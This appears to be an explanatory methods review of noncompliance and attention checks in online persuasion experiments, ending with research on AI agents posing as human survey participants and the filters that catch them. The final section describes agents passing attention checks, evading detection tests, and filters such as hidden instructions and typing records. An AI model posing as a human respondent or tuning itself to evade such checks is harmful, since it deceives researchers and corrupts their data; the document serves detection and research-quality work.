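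Teams without a placebo can use an analysis based on principal ignorability, which *Improving precision through design and analysis in experiments with noncompliance* describes as largely overlooked in political science. It assumes that, after adjusting for traits measured beforehand, outcomes under the same condition are similar for people who would take the treatment and people who would not. This is hard to believe if people read an appeal because they already care about its subject and the team never asked about that interest.

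### Recording who would have seen an ad

Online advertisers have the same problem on a larger scale, since the people who see an ad can be 3% or less of those who were online and eligible to see it. Some use public service announcements as placebos, but these no longer work on platforms that choose a suitable audience for each ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) gives the example of an expensive shoe brand that shows its control group an ad for a sea turtle charity. The platform shows the shoe ad to people who visit fashion sites and the turtle ad to people who visit nature sites. Buyers of expensive shoes are more common among the visitors to fashion sites, so the shoe ad looks effective even if it has no effect on sales.

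Their solution is to show people in the control group the ads they would have seen if the shoe brand had not been advertising, and to record each time the platform would have chosen the shoe ad. Researchers can use these records, the "ghost ads" of the title, to identify who in the control group would have seen the shoe ad, without using a placebo.

A website can reject an ad after the platform has selected it, and the platform can't observe whether a site would have rejected an ad it never sent. The version the team built at Google therefore runs a simulated auction for people in both arms before the real one. The analysis compares the two arms among people whom the simulation predicted would see the ad, then divides the difference by the share of them in the treatment arm who actually saw it. This is the CACE formula applied to a group in which almost everyone in the treatment arm is exposed.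 In a test with an online sports retailer, that share was 99.9%.

The test included 566,377 people whom the simulation predicted would see the retailer's ads. The ads increased visits to its website by 17% and sales by 11%. Across the outcomes, the ITT estimates had between 5.9 and 16.4 times the variance of the estimates for these people, so a trial using ITT would have needed roughly 6 to 16 times as many people for the same precision. In an earlier study, the estimate using placebo ads was 31% more precise than the ITT estimate, which Johnson and colleagues equate to a 110% increase in sample size. About a quarter of that improvement came from ignoring purchases people made before seeing their first ad.

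The comparison is sound only for the first ad each person would have seen. After that, the platform responds to what people do, so someone who visits the retailer's site because of the ad may see more ads than their counterpart in the control group. Comparing people who saw, or would have seen, ten ads would therefore reintroduce selection bias. Similarly, a team studying a chatbot can compare people who would start a conversation, but comparing people who complete a given number of turns would introduce bias because that number depends on what the model writes.

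A search company could use this method to measure the effect of AI summaries by recording every control-group search for which it would have displayed one. It would then know which control-group users would have been shown a summary, but not which of them would have read it.

### AI summaries in search results

Xu and colleagues tested AI-written summaries of search results in April 2025 on 2,004 American adults from Prolific. Each mock search page covered raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, and listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. GPT-4o wrote summaries that emphasised either the benefits or the harms, using only information from those results. The 396 people in the control group therefore had access to the same information without a summary.

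The study measured the main outcomes for everyone, so the estimates are intention-to-treat (ITT) effects. Attitudes towards the product or practice averaged 3.43 on a six-point scale in the control group. Summaries of benefits raised them by 0.38 and summaries of harms lowered them by 0.40. Harm summaries also reduced people's intention to consume the product by 0.35, while the increase of 0.15 from benefit summaries was too small to distinguish from zero.

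These estimates adjust for familiarity with the topic and general trust in AI, which is a weakness because participants reported both after seeing the page, and a summary could have affected their answers. The adjustment made almost no difference, though. The unadjusted averages differ from the control group's by 0.38 in each direction.

Three other outcomes came only from people who said they had noticed and read the summary: how useful they found it, how much they trusted it, and whether they would keep or disable such summaries in future. The share of people who said this varied by condition.

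| Summary | Shown | Said they noticed and read it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, top of page | 406 | 318 (78.3%) |
| Benefits, middle of page | 401 | 289 (72.1%) |
| Harms, top of page | 402 | 309 (76.9%) |
| Harms, middle of page | 399 | 298 (74.7%) |

People who qualified rated summaries of harms as more useful than summaries of benefits. Xu and colleagues checked whether the restriction could have caused this. The share of people who qualified did not differ significantly across the four conditions (p = 0.18), and those who qualified in each condition were similar in age, gender, race, politics and education. The researchers took this as a sign that the restriction had not systematically biased the sample.

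Even if the two groups of readers are balanced on demographics, they may differ in their existing opinions of the topic, which are the most likely source of bias. Someone who distrusts raw milk may read a summary of its harms and skip one that praises it, while an enthusiast does the reverse. The groups could then match in number, age and party, but the usefulness ratings would come from people with different opinions of raw milk. The study didn't ask for opinions on the topic before the page appeared, so the data can't rule this out.

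The test of the four shares may also have missed a difference. When the conditions are grouped by position, 77.6% of people qualified with the summary at the top and 73.4% with it in the middle, a gap right at the usual threshold for significance. People could plausibly have overlooked summaries in the middle more often. Grouping by content gives 75.2% for benefits and 75.8% for harms. Unequal shares therefore cast more doubt on the finding that position made no difference to usefulness or trust than on the finding about harms.

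People who skipped a summary can't say how useful it was, so that question had to be restricted somehow. Participants didn't need to have read a summary to say whether they would disable AI summaries, so asking all of them would have given an intention-to-treat estimate for that outcome.

### Errors in reports of exposure

About one in five participants in the search experiment were wrong about whether their page had contained a summary. Some who had a summary said there was none, and some who didn't have one said they had seen one. Xu and colleagues kept all these participants in the main analysis, partly to avoid selection bias. They noted that the summary's label was small and that people might read the text without realising AI had written it. One participant later wrote to say they had answered "no" by mistake. People who failed to recognise a summary spent an average of 91 seconds on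 the page, not much less than the 101 seconds for those who recognised it.

When the researchers dropped the 387 people who had answered incorrectly, the main results followed the same pattern. This is weak support because the correct answer was "yes" in four conditions and "no" in the control group, so the exclusion may have kept different kinds of people in the control group than in the other conditions.

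These errors also make the CACE uncertain. About 75% of people shown a benefit summary said they had read it, so dividing its effect on attitudes by that share gives 0.38 / 0.75, or about 0.50. If everyone else also read the text but didn't notice the label, the right divisor would be 1 and the effect on readers would be 0.38. If some people said they had read a summary they had only glanced at, the effect on actual readers could exceed 0.50. Time spent on the page, a rough independent check, averaged about 99 seconds with a summary and 86 without. The difference is 13 seconds, but reading 100 words takes about 24 seconds at a normal speed. This suggests that many people skimmed the summary, unless they read it in full and spent less time on the results below it.

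Such errors affect the CACE less than they affect an analysis that keeps only reported readers, because the CACE formula uses the share of people exposed, not which people they were. If 50 readers say they skipped the text and 50 people who skipped it say they read it, the errors cancel out. If the errors mostly run one way, the CACE will be too small when too many people are counted as exposed and too large when too few are.

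Participants can pass a multiple-choice check by guessing, which is an error of the first kind. *Bounding causal effects in survey experiments with noncompliance or inattention* (Tyler, 2025) reanalyses a German experiment by Dancygier and Wiedemann in which people read about either companies buying up apartments for profit or the health benefits of broccoli. Among participants who had passed an attention check beforehand, the text about apartments increased support for expropriating large property companies from 60% to 69%.

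Participants later answered a four-option question about what the text had said, and 74% of those assigned the apartment text answered correctly. Dividing 9 points by 0.74 gives a CACE of about 12 points. But if people who had not taken in the text guessed at random, a quarter of them would have answered correctly. The share who had taken it in would then be (0.74 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 65%, and the CACE would be about 14 points.

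Including only participants who passed the check gives an effect of 13 points. This looks similar, but it depends on more than how many people guessed. In the broccoli group, 78% passed, so the people who passed may differ between the two groups. Tyler calculates bounds on the effect for people who would take in whichever text they were shown, allowing for guessing and for any pattern of differences between those who passed in each group. Under the weakest assumptions in the analysis, the effect could be anywhere from −57 to +87 points.

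## Experiments on attention checks

Any estimate of the effect on readers requires knowing who was reading, and most teams use attention checks to find out. Psychologists adopted these checks as they moved experiments from laboratories to the web, where no experimenter is in the room with the participants. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) looked at the 139 articles that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published in 2019 and found that researchers had used attention checks to exclude participants in 42% of them.

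*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* treats two problems caused by inattention as measurement error. People may answer the outcome questions carelessly, or they may never take in the message whose effect the team wants to measure. A check that detects one problem may miss the other, because either can occur alone. For example, someone can scroll past an appeal but still answer honestly when asked to sign, or read it closely but be bored by the time the questions arrive.

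### Types of check

All but the last two sample items below come from Lundmark and colleagues. The last two come from *Analyze the Attentive & Bypass Bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023), which developed the mock vignette, a neutral practice text that everyone reads before the experiment.

| Check | Sample item | Whom it identifies | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | "Please select 'Slightly disagree' below" | People who click without reading the question | Passes people who read short questions but skim long texts |
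| Screener hidden in a long text | A question about hobbies, with an introduction telling participants to ignore the list and write that they have read the instructions | People who skim instructions | Fails careful people who skip what looks like a preamble |
| Factual question about the message | Who sent the invitations in the story, you or a friend? | People who did not take in the message | Passes half of those who guess between two answers |
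| Mock vignette | After a short news text: for how long may publishers withhold publicly funded research? | People who do not take in texts of this kind | Misses people whose attention changes when the real message appears |
| Response time | A hidden timer on the page with the message | People who left too soon to have read it | Passes people who left the page open and did something else |

The instructed-response item is the easiest attention check to pass. *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures* (Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, 2023) includes a version with a note to participants that the item is there to make sure an attentive person is answering and not an automated program, but AI agents can follow the instruction too.

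Of the four question types, only factual questions concern the message itself, but participants answer them after assignment, so excluding those who fail can bias the comparison. A mock vignette avoids this problem by measuring attention before assignment. Kane, Velez and Barabas wrote vignettes of about 140 words on subjects such as stadium licences and sulphur emissions from ships, avoiding anything partisan or emotional. Participants read one and answered up to three questions about it, on separate pages and without being able to go back, before entering an experimental condition. A mock vignette should look like the real text but cover a different topic, because one on the same topic could influence opinions before the experiment starts.

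Questions about a text also test memory and reading ability. In a sample from NORC, a research organisation that recruits its panel by random sampling, 81% of participants knew that the practice text was about voter registration, but only 36% picked the organisation it quoted from five possible answers. If everyone who did not know the name guessed at random, only (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 20%, knew it. Many of the others had presumably read the text but forgotten the name.

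Timers need no extra question, and participants do not notice them. In one experiment by Kane, Velez and Barabas, a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally was about 240 words long, which takes nearly a minute to read. People who had passed the earlier check spent an average of 68 seconds on the story, and those who had failed spent 28. Researchers still have to choose a cutoff, and in Harden's legislator experiment that choice greatly changed the estimated effect on readers.

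### What changes when researchers drop people who fail

Lundmark and colleagues have by far the largest collection of data on attention checks. Four American laboratories discovered 20 experimental effects and repeated each study five times in online panels between 2015 and 2019, with an attention check after every experiment. One laboratory had deleted the data of everyone who failed, which left 66 data collections with 194,433 participants. Of these participants, 60% passed, with pass rates ranging from 34% to 87%.

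| Participants analysed | Average effect (regression coefficient) | Significant results out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.05 | 57 |
| Those who passed | 0.06 | 57 |
| Those who failed | 0.02 | 22 in the expected direction, 5 in the opposite one |

Excluding 77,000 people therefore hardly changed the conclusions. Two effects became significant and two stopped being significant. The last row is more surprising, because only about three of the 66 results would have been significant by chance, in either direction, if people who failed had taken in nothing. Lundmark and colleagues conclude that these people were clearly paying some attention.

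The effect was 0.08 larger among people who passed a manipulation check than among those who failed it, and 0.04 larger among those who passed an instructed-response check. There was no difference with a hidden screener, and no clear difference with a seriousness check, which asks people whether the researchers should use their data (0.02, p = 0.39).

This is weaker evidence for manipulation checks than it looks, because all the checks came after the experiment and answers to manipulation checks depend more than answers to other checks on what the participant has just read. Some of the 0.08 could therefore be selection bias. The experiments also seem to have used different checks, and some experiments may depend more on close reading than others.

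Kane, Velez and Barabas avoided the first of these difficulties because they ran their attention check before assigning participants to conditions. In each of two studies, they asked one question about a text on prison sentences and then repeated a known experiment. One experiment tested whether criticism of student loan forgiveness reduces support for it. The other tested whether stressing public safety instead of free speech reduces support for allowing a Klan rally. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale.

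| Experiment | Participants | Passed | Effect on everyone | Effect on those who passed | Effect on those who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student loans (Mechanical Turk) | 603 | 71% | −0.63 | −0.72 | −0.41 |
| Klan rally (Qualtrics) | 1,040 | 64% | −0.46 | −0.51 | −0.36 |

Here too, people who failed attention checks responded more than half as strongly as people who passed. In the rally experiment, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

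Three attention-check questions distinguished attentive from inattentive people much better than one. In the NORC sample, criticism of loan forgiveness lowered support for it by about 4 points out of 100 among people who got none of the three right, and by nearly 20 among those who got all of them right. In a further Mechanical Turk study, participants read about a man on welfare who was either injured or unwilling to work. Describing him as unwilling to work rather than injured raised support for stricter welfare rules by 8 points out of 100 among people with no correct answers and by 58 among people with three.

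In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), Berinsky, Margolis and Sances similarly found that a single screener is not the most effective way to improve data quality. They advised researchers to use several and to present results for people at different levels of attention.

People who pass also differ in other ways, so these comparisons do not prove that attention alone makes the effect larger. To check whether those differences mattered, Kane, Velez and Barabas let the effect vary with age, race and the other traits that predicted passing. The link between passing and the size of the effect barely changed in most of their studies, but in the rally experiment the estimated gap shrank by a third.

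### The cost in precision and in who remains

Excluding participants who fail an attention check can increase the estimated effect, but the smaller sample makes the estimate noisier. If answers vary about as much among those who pass as in the whole sample, keeping a share p of participants multiplies the standard error by 1/√p. The exclusion strengthens the evidence only if the effect grows by more than this factor.

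In the student loan experiment, keeping only the 71% of participants who passed the check raises the standard error by about 19% and the effect by 14%. In the rally experiment, the standard error rises by 25% and the effect by 11%. In the laboratories' studies, the increases are 29% and about 20%, though rounding makes the second figure very rough. In all three cases the standard error grows at least as much as the effect, which is consistent with the number of significant results staying at 57. A good set of several questions can do better because it increases the effect more.

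Dropping participants who fail attention checks also changes the makeup of the sample. In four of the five samples that Kane, Velez and Barabas analysed, older participants did clearly better on the checks. In the Qualtrics sample, participants at the 75th percentile of age were 18 percentage points more likely to pass than those at the 25th. Black participants did worse in every sample, by between 9 and 18 points after adjusting for other traits, and Hispanic participants did worse in most.

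The evidence on education is less consistent. More educated people did better in the NORC sample and slightly better in a large sample from the panel marketplace Lucid, but not on Mechanical Turk. One possible reason is that the NORC practice text was harder to read. It scored 29 on a standard readability scale, which corresponds to college-graduate English, while the others scored between 40 and 50. A difficult text can lead researchers to exclude less educated people who read it but didn't understand it.

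Dropping respondents who failed a single question changed the Qualtrics sample only slightly, raising the average age from 46 to 49. But requiring three correct answers would have kept just 19% of the NORC sample. An estimate from such a group can be accurate for that group and still poorly predict how a message would affect the public, especially if younger people respond to chatbots differently.

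### Whether early questions change the result

Moving a check to before the message avoids one bias but may introduce another, because early questions can prime people. Blackwell and colleagues cite earlier work in which some priming effects lasted for weeks, but also two recent studies that found little priming. Albertson and Jessee asked questions about racial resentment either before or after an experiment on the wording of welfare questions, and the order hardly changed the results. Sheagley and Clifford compared asking such questions just before an experiment with asking them in an earlier survey, and found similar effects.

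A team can calculate the largest error that priming could cause without knowing how strong the priming is. Suppose the national park appeal raises signing by 6 points among people who passed an early check, and that answering the check changes the signing decision of at most 2% of people in each arm, always in the same direction. Each arm's signing rate is then off by at most 2 points in that direction, so the difference between the arms is also off by at most 2. Without the check, the effect would have been between 4 and 8 points. If the team compares the appeal's effect among people who passed with its effect among people who failed, the error could be as large as 4 points.

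Blackwell and colleagues apply this reasoning to an experiment in Kenya, in which voters heard a campaign speech that either did or did not mention land disputes. The original researchers wanted to know whether the land speech worked better on people who felt their own land was insecure. They asked half the participants about their land insecurity before the speech and the rest afterwards. Ignoring sampling error, the estimated difference among those asked before the speech would stay positive unless priming affected about 20% of people. Among those asked afterwards, the sign became uncertain once asking late changed the reported insecurity of just 7%. The sample was small enough that the sign was in doubt anyway, but in this case the result was more sensitive to bias from asking late than from asking early.

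An attention check is a milder case than a question about land, because it need not relate to the topic of the message. It could still make people more alert. Lundmark, Silber and colleagues list this as a reason for using checks, since participants may then answer the rest of the survey more thoroughly. In a persuasion study it can also be a drawback, because people who have just been tested may read an appeal more closely than they would in everyday life.

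Kane, Velez and Barabas tested for such side effects by leaving out the practice text for randomly chosen participants in three samples, including a quarter of those from Qualtrics and NORC. The experiments produced similar effects with and without it. They all used short written texts, so a team testing a long chatbot conversation would benefit from repeating the comparison in a pilot study. Blackwell and colleagues also suggest asking sensitive questions in a separate, earlier survey, so that priming has time to wear off. A separate survey works less well for measuring attention, which can change from one day to the next.

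### Attention checks in a trial of cancer screening messages

*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) used checks before and after the message. The researchers recruited Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had colorectal cancer screening, or were unsure whether they had. One group read a pamphlet that the language model GPT-4.1 wrote for someone of their age, gender, education and politics. Another talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. A third read a patient leaflet from the medical journal JAMA, and the control group read a story about a cat and a dog in a storm. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on their task. Participants rated how likely they were to have a stool test and a colonoscopy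 within a year, from 0 to 100, before and after the task.

The team assigned people to groups unusually early, before inviting them to the main survey. It found 1,299 eligible people through a screening survey and randomised them all, and 984 went on to start the main survey. The first attention check was among the opening questions and the second came after the message. The page also ran an invisible reCAPTCHA, a Google tool that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks without asking them anything. The rule was to exclude anyone who failed either check or scored below 0.5 on the reCAPTCHA.

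Of the 984, 45 left before the final questions and 24 failed a check, which leaves the 915 in the main analysis. Since this accounts for everyone, either nobody scored below 0.5 on the reCAPTCHA or the team removed low scorers before counting the 984. The table leaves out the 24 who failed a check, and the text of the trial report gives only a total for them. The effects are differences from the control group in points out of 100, adjusted for each person's first rating.

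| Group | Started | Left before the outcome | Analysed | Effect on stool test | Effect on colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story (control) | 252 | 5 (2.0%) | 247 | – | – |
| JAMA leaflet | 242 | 10 (4.1%) | 232 | +7.5 | +5.3 |
| AI pamphlet | 233 | 17 (7.3%) | 216 | +12.9 | +5.9 |
| AI chatbot | 233 | 13 (5.6%) | 220 | +13.8 | +4.6 |

The first check came after assignment, but it cannot have biased the comparison if everyone had received the same invitations and opening questions up to that point. For the same reason, losing the 315 people who never started probably didn't bias it. The second check could have, because three minutes with a chatbot may leave people in a different state of mind than three minutes with a story.

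Only 24 people were excluded, so we can estimate how much leaving them out could have distorted the results. Suppose all 24 were in the chatbot group, and the chatbot lowered their interest in a stool test by 50 points. With them included, the effect on that group would be (220 × 13.75 − 24 × 50) / 244, or about 7.5 points instead of 13.8. The chatbot would still outperform the story, but its 6.2-point lead over the JAMA leaflet would disappear. This scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that an exclusion that matters little for one comparison can seriously affect another.

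Dropout differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.04), with both AI groups losing more people than either of the other two. Sehgal and colleagues repeated the analysis including the 45 people who left, assuming that their ratings had not changed. The effects on stool tests fell only slightly, to 12.9 points for the chatbot, 11.9 for the AI pamphlet and 7.1 for the leaflet.

The analysed groups also differ in education (p = 0.008). People with no more than a high school education make up 15.8% of the control group and 14.7% of the leaflet group, but only 8.6% of the chatbot group and 7.9% of the pamphlet group. Chance is the more likely cause, because dropout and failed checks could explain the difference only if most of the people lost from the AI groups had little schooling. The team did not adjust its results for education, though it did adjust for age, race, politics and many other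 traits.

Both AI formats raised interest in stool tests more than the leaflet did, but neither did better than the leaflet for colonoscopies. On stool tests, the AI pamphlet's lead over the leaflet was weaker than the other AI format's. It was 5.3 points in the main analysis, but 4.2 points with a p-value of 0.05 when the team compared how much each group's ratings had changed. The ratings measured stated intentions, and nobody checked who was later screened.

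The chatbot and the pamphlet differed by only 0.9 points on stool tests, although people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether the difference was smaller than a chosen margin. They set the margin at 4.3 points after seeing the data, and the 90% confidence interval ran from −3.1 to 4.8. A difference larger than the margin therefore remained possible, and they do not claim that the two formats work equally well.

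### Choosing a rule and reporting it

A team that wants to exclude inattentive people should check their attention before assigning them to groups, or at least before the groups' experiences diverge. If the message is long, several questions about a practice text test attention better than one instructed-response item. Checks after the message can still show whether people noticed it, but the team should not use them to decide whom to analyse.

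The team should also write down the rule before it sees any results. Otherwise, with six checks, it could require anything from zero to six correct answers and choose among the seven resulting samples and estimates.

Kane, Velez and Barabas recommend reporting the effect on the full sample first, then the effects at higher levels of attention, along with the pass rates and any change in the makeup of the sample. If the effect grows steadily with attention, inattention has probably diluted the full-sample result. If even the most attentive people show no effect, the problem is more likely to be the message than inattention.

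In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that prompted believers in conspiracy theories to reflect on what was uncertain about those theories. The believers held their theories less firmly afterwards. The main analysis excluded anyone who failed any of six attention checks. In an appendix, Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis behind every central result with everyone who had passed at least three checks, and the results were substantively identical.

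This is good evidence that the finding does not depend on an especially strict rule. But the looser rule still excluded people who failed four or more of the six checks, so the analysis provides little evidence about the least attentive participants. The checks were also spread through the survey. If some came after the conversation, any bias they caused would affect both analyses, so the agreement between the two does not rule it out.

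## Tests of bot filters and estimates of AI-written responses

Attention checks can catch people who are not reading, but they are much less useful against software that reads every word, or against a person who reads a question and pastes in an answer from ChatGPT. People often use "bots" to mean any of four different problems, and a filter that stops one may do nothing about the others.

### Four problems and their filters

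| Problem | What happens | Filters that can catch it | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bots | A simple program fills in answers at random or by a fixed rule | CAPTCHAs, attention checks, pairs of questions that need consistent answers | Little, because the answers rarely make sense together |
| AI agents | Software built on a language model reads each page and answers it | Typing, mouse and device records, CAPTCHA-type scores, instructions that only software can see | Agents tailored to a known set of filters |
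| AI-written responses | A person takes the survey but has a language model write some of the answers | Records of pasting and of switching tabs, text classifiers | People who ask a model which box to tick |
| Duplicate or fraudulent accounts | One person runs several accounts or poses as someone else | Identity documents, phone numbers, device and location data | Verified members who let someone else, or an agent, answer |

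A CAPTCHA is a test meant to tell people from software. Version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA shows users a box to tick and sometimes a photo puzzle. Version 3 gives users a score they don't see, like the one in the cancer screening trial.

Neither version of reCAPTCHA can detect a person who pastes in AI text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is an unreliable count of AI use because it includes people who copied text from the page without pasting anything back. For the main study, the researchers added two reCAPTCHA checkpoints, and only 0.2% of participants failed to get past them.

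Panels do most of the account vetting. CloudResearch states that everyone on its Connect panel must show a government identity document and take a matching selfie. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes checking panel members' phone numbers, public records and locations. Such checks make it hard to open many accounts, but they can't establish whether the member, someone else or an AI answers a survey after a verified member logs in.

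Some apparent bots are people. *Data quality in online crowdsourced surveys* mentions recent US indictments over schemes that paid people to impersonate legitimate survey takers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman, who has looked into the question for more than ten years, says humans are clearly the main problem online.

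### Westwood's AI agent and the dispute over it

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested how well an AI agent could pass for a survey participant. The agent took each of 20 attention checks 300 times, with a new invented identity every time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made no errors on 18 of the checks.

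These trials repeat 20 questions, so they are better evidence about those questions than about attention checks in general. To save time, Westwood also generated the answers without entering them on a live survey page. The 99.8% figure therefore measures the quality of the answers and does not take typing or mouse records into account.

Westwood also calculated how many fake respondents it would take to change a poll's result, using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign with an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fakes who all backed the same candidate would have changed who was ahead. Adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,599 people, a one-point lead is about 16 people, so 17 extra supporters of the other candidate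 would reverse it.

Random assignment makes an experiment less vulnerable to this kind of interference because it spreads fake respondents across the arms. Fifty fakes who sign every petition would raise the signing rate by a similar amount in both arms and barely change the difference between them.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood overstates the threat by conflating people who get help from a language model, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate in a panel without human involvement. They accept that an agent can complete a survey it is given. But to do damage on a panel, it would also need an account with a credible history and a way to avoid the monitoring that panels run across many surveys. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this.

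Andrew Gordon, one of the reply's five authors, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company, whose business Westwood's warning could hurt. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026.

Westwood introduces the threat of AI agents in online panels by citing *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), in which 34% of panel participants reported using language models to help them answer open-ended questions. Those participants were people, so the figure does not show how many agents are present. Westwood does not claim that agents dominate panels, and doubts that anyone can measure their number exactly.

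Another complaint in the reply, that Westwood withheld the code, is only partly right. Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the responses but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey.

Westwood and Frederick called AI contamination of surveys "real and substantial" in the title of a letter published in early 2026. According to *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), the letter reports an audit that used typing speed and pasting to detect AI on one platform. Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter omits the questionnaire, the sampling protocol and the analysis. They also see no sign that the audit used established methods of discouraging AI use, so they think it found a higher rate of AI responses than most researchers would. Fast typing and pasting can also come from a person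 with a chatbot open in another tab, so an audit of this kind may count people as agents.

A related dispute concerns psychology experiments that measure reaction times. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suggested that bots might have caused odd patterns of response times in one of their Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with data from a similar offline task, and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded.

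Van der Stigchel's group conceded the point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but added videos of bots completing three typical tasks. The videos show that bots can do these tasks, but there was no longer any evidence that bots had entered the original dataset.

### Which filters catch AI agents

Three teams have run AI agents through surveys that contained several filters. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's Operator complete a survey 100 times in spring 2025. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports a test by Prolific in which five agents completed a survey 25 times each, alongside 125 people. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 detection tests on commercial and purpose-built agents and on 211 people, who took the survey in person so the team knew they were human.

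In the table, a reverse shibboleth is a question that software can answer but hardly any human can, such as a request for a program in the old language Fortran. A hidden instruction is text, invisible to people, that instructs software to give an unlikely answer.

| Filter | Martherus and colleagues: Operator | Gordon: agents caught / humans passed | Zhang and colleagues: among the effective tests? |
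|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Not detected | 32% / 86% | No |
| Reverse shibboleths | Detected | 47% / 69% | Yes, in a version with several parts |
| reCAPTCHA score | Not detected | 96% / 93% | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | Not detected | – | Yes, in two versions |
| Typing or pasting records | Detected | – | Yes, the most effective |
| Mouse tracking | – | 94% / 96% | – |
| Prolific's own bot check | – | 100% / 100% | – |

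Attention checks were a poor defence in all three tests. Typing and pasting records did well in both tests that included them. The results for the other filters depend on the agent, the wording and the cutoff. For example, Prolific's agents had an average reCAPTCHA score of 0.69, and the 96% comes from flagging everyone below 0.9. The cancer screening trial by Sehgal and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, which would probably have let many of these agents through.

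The perfect score for Prolific's own check comes from a test of 125 people and 125 agent runs. A check that wrongly flags 2.4% of people would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 125. Westwood has also objected, in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), that outside researchers cannot examine the tool. In July 2026, CloudResearch presented plans for a contest that would address this problem for the whole industry. In *The Bot Olympics* (2026), Paris describes how judges at MIT would mix agents with real people and score each company's detector on the agents it catches and the people it wrongly flags.

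Zhang and colleagues flagged a participant as a possible AI agent if the participant failed any of the five effective tests. This rule flagged every commercial agent working from simple instructions, every autonomous agent using an extended version of Westwood's prompt, and all six agents that outside experts had designed without seeing the survey. Agents with human help were harder to detect, and one of them passed in a third of its runs.

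The tests never detected an agent built by one expert who knew all of them and could practise on the survey, though this agent did not face the reCAPTCHA test. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Westwood estimates that an ordinary agent costs about $0.05 to run on a survey that pays $1.50. For now, good filters catch the agents that are cheap enough to make money.

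Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on this study, are little reassured by that, because the cost of running agents has been falling rapidly and operators can learn from every published set of tests which behaviour to suppress. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests. A persuasion team can do this and remain transparent by registering its exclusion rule privately and publishing it after collecting the data.

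Text classifiers, which estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, are a weaker defence against agents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated AI answers to three real surveys and mixed them with the human ones. Existing classifiers readily detected simple AI use, but did little better than guessing when an agent imitated an entire respondent, with a background and consistent views. Combining several behavioural cues improved detection, though Wang and colleagues note that careful instructions can suppress any single cue.

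### How many participants are bots

The newest rates by platform come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the same survey on seven platforms. The last column roughly corrects for people whom the tests wrongly flag. It subtracts 2.4 percentage points from each rate, because 2.4% of in-person participants failed a test, and divides the result by 0.976. This assumes that the tests catch every agent and that people at home fail as often as people tested in person.

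| Source of participants | People | Failed the typing test | Failed any of five tests | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
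| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

With samples this small, the ranking of platforms with similar rates means little. Prolific's 6.0% is only 12 people and doesn't differ significantly from the in-person rate. But the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is far too large to be due to chance.

The corrected estimates probably overstate the number of agents. People at home can look up an answer or paste text, which they could not easily do in front of a research assistant, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could make real people fail. However, an agent with human help might pass, which would lower the estimates.

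Gordon and colleagues found far lower rates in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preregistered study of 5,200 participants from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% of participants on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the team ran three AI chatbots through the survey, however, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all measures. The team therefore thinks most of the flagged cases were old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, according to Retraction Watch, and two of the authors work there.

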